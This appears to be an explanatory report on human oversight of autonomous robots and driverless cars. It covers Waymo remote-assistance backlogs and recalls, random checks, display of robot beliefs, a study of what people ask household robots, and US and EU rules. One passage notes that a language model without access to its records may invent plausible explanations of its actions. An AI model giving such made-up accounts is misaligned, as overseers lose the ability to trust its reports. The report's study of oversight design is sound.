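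Staffing that is adequate on an ordinary day can fail when one event makes many robots unsure at once. If 70 people each need 20 seconds per answer, they can handle 210 requests a minute. If 300 cars in a fleet of 3,000 ask within the same minute, 90 of them have to wait. Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars.

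Narrow questions may also work badly in such a situation. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some cars were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. This is difficult if remote assistance treats every car separately, because someone would need a view of the whole street, which no single car's question provides.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed "more decisively". This should reduce the backlog, but people will also check fewer of the cars' decisions.

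In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported that its cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones, partly because the cars failed to recognize the zones. A car that does not recognize a construction zone has no reason to ask about it, much like the robot that is almost sure its container is empty. The other cause was that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, and a factual answer might not have corrected that. The remedies in a later version of the report include more remote assistance for cars that have already entered such a zone.

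The problem returned after the update. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area near San Francisco on November 5, and that another tried the next day to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways starting November 11, and the company paused freeway rides everywhere.

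Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo has recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars twice. One recall followed 11 incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 9, none of which caused a collision or injury. The other concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand, a problem for which Waymo had no remedy by November 30. It is unclear from these reports whether the cars asked for help.

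### Showing people what the robot believes

People can catch a robot's confident mistakes if it displays its picture of the state and lets them correct it. The display might read "container 1: empty, container 2: unsure, container 3: empty". People then report only what is wrong, which takes less work than describing everything. The display must include the values the robot is sure of, because a list of only its doubts would hide a mistake about container 1.

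Suppose the person notices a wrong entry half the time, and the robot carries the container carefully whenever they do. The chance of a spill falls from 50% to 25%, and the expected loss falls from 5 to 3. The benefit disappears if people approve the list without reading it, as they may do with any guess a robot displays.

The robot also has to update its estimates when a person corrects it. A designer could keep its estimate of the chance that a container is full from falling below 5%. If a person who is right 95% of the time then said that the container was full, the estimate would rise from 5% to 50%, and the robot would carry the container carefully. A blank field for "anything else" would let people mention the loose lid, but a planner with no property for loose lids could do little with this except stop or call for help.

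### Asking without being in doubt

A robot can also ask some questions on a schedule or at random, whether or not it is unsure. Waymo wrote in its letter that its cars sometimes ask as an extra safeguard, even when they could confidently proceed.

In the container example, after subtracting 0.5 for the check itself, a check gains 3.5 if the true chance is 0.5 and loses 0.42 if the robot's estimate of 0.01 is right. Random checks therefore produce an immediate net gain only if at least 11% of the robot's confident estimates are this badly wrong.

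Checks can still be worthwhile at a lower error rate because they test the robot's confidence. If each container had a 0.01 chance of being full, as the robot estimates, 20 checks would find two or more full containers less than 2% of the time. Finding two would therefore be strong evidence that the estimate is too low, and the designer could correct the robot's estimates for every later container.

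Scheduled checks, for example at the start of a shift, are easier for people to plan around, but random checks are better for measuring errors that occur at particular times of day. Both add to the person's work, and if the user has limited the number of questions, either kind leaves fewer questions for cases where the robot is unsure.

### Stopping when nobody answers

If nobody replies, some robots act on their best guess, but a robot can stop instead. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe without an answer, for example by pulling off the freeway. Zoox's cars can also pull over if they lose contact with staff.

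Stopping when a question goes unanswered protects against absent or overloaded staff, provided the robot has somewhere safe to stop. The San Francisco power cut showed that waiting in traffic can itself cause problems. If a robot stops too often, people have a reason to make it ask less, like the user who raised a temperature limit to avoid more questions. Stopping also doesn't prevent mistakes the robot makes confidently, because it never asks about them.

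### Letting the person ask the questions

An overseer who can question the robot does not have to wait until it is unsure. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025) studied what people would want to know. The researchers showed 100 people online a selection of 15 videos and seven written scenarios about household robots, and collected 1,893 questions. They sorted these into 12 categories and asked participants how important it was that a robot could answer each question.

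The most common questions, at 21.4%, were about details of what the robot had done. Another 12.6% were about its abilities, and 10.7% were about how well the task had gone. Only 6.1% were about potential problems, such as what would happen if the robot dropped something, but participants rated these the most important, at 4.01 out of 5. Questions about why the robot had done something averaged 3.58.

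The 76 participants with little robot experience asked more often for simple facts:

| Type of question | Share among less experienced people | Share among more experienced people |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot did | 23.3% | 15.7% |
| The state of the surroundings | 9.8% | 3.1% |

More experienced participants asked more about potential problems and how the robot made decisions. A robot that displays its picture of the state would therefore answer some of the questions novices tend to ask. It might also need to prompt novices to consider what could go wrong.

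Some questions that people ask a robot can reveal a gap in its model. One participant asked, "Did you check the smoke alarm was functional before you started cooking?" If the robot has no record of smoke alarms, it would have to say so to answer honestly. Others asked how a robot knew something, such as whether dishes were clean. Asking the same question about container 1 might reveal that the robot was relying on a poor camera image.

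Asking a robot questions helps an overseer only if the answers reflect what the robot recorded. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model without access to those records may invent a plausible explanation. Their participants never received answers, so the study shows what people want to ask but not whether asking helps them catch mistakes.

People also asked different kinds of questions about the written scenarios than about the videos. Questions about details of what the robot did made up 36% of those about the written scenarios, which were brief reports of work done while the user was away, but only 16% of those about the videos. Someone who returns to a finished job may therefore need a record of past states as well as the current one.

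### What the law requires

Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance to driverless cars, such as how quickly staff must respond or what qualifications they need. The office announced plans for a bill that would set standards for staff location, staff qualifications and connection delays, and would require companies to report more.

States can set their own rules. Zoox, for example, says in its letter that its staff training meets California's requirements. A regulator can also restrict how the cars drive without specifying how people oversee them, as California did with its freeway ban. Waymo has to show that its cars detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before the state will lift the ban.

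The European Union's Machinery Regulation is more general. It applies from January 2027 and covers autonomous mobile machines such as warehouse vehicles, but not ordinary road vehicles. If such a machine needs a supervisor, that person must be able to stop it remotely and receive a complete and accurate view of its movements and working area. The machine must also alert the supervisor to dangers that require action. Narrow questions alone would not meet these requirements, because they give the supervisor neither the complete view nor a way to stop the machine.

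The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. People must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. These duties do not yet apply to robots that use AI as a safety component. The Act originally set August 2027 as the starting date for such products, and in 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it by up to a year.
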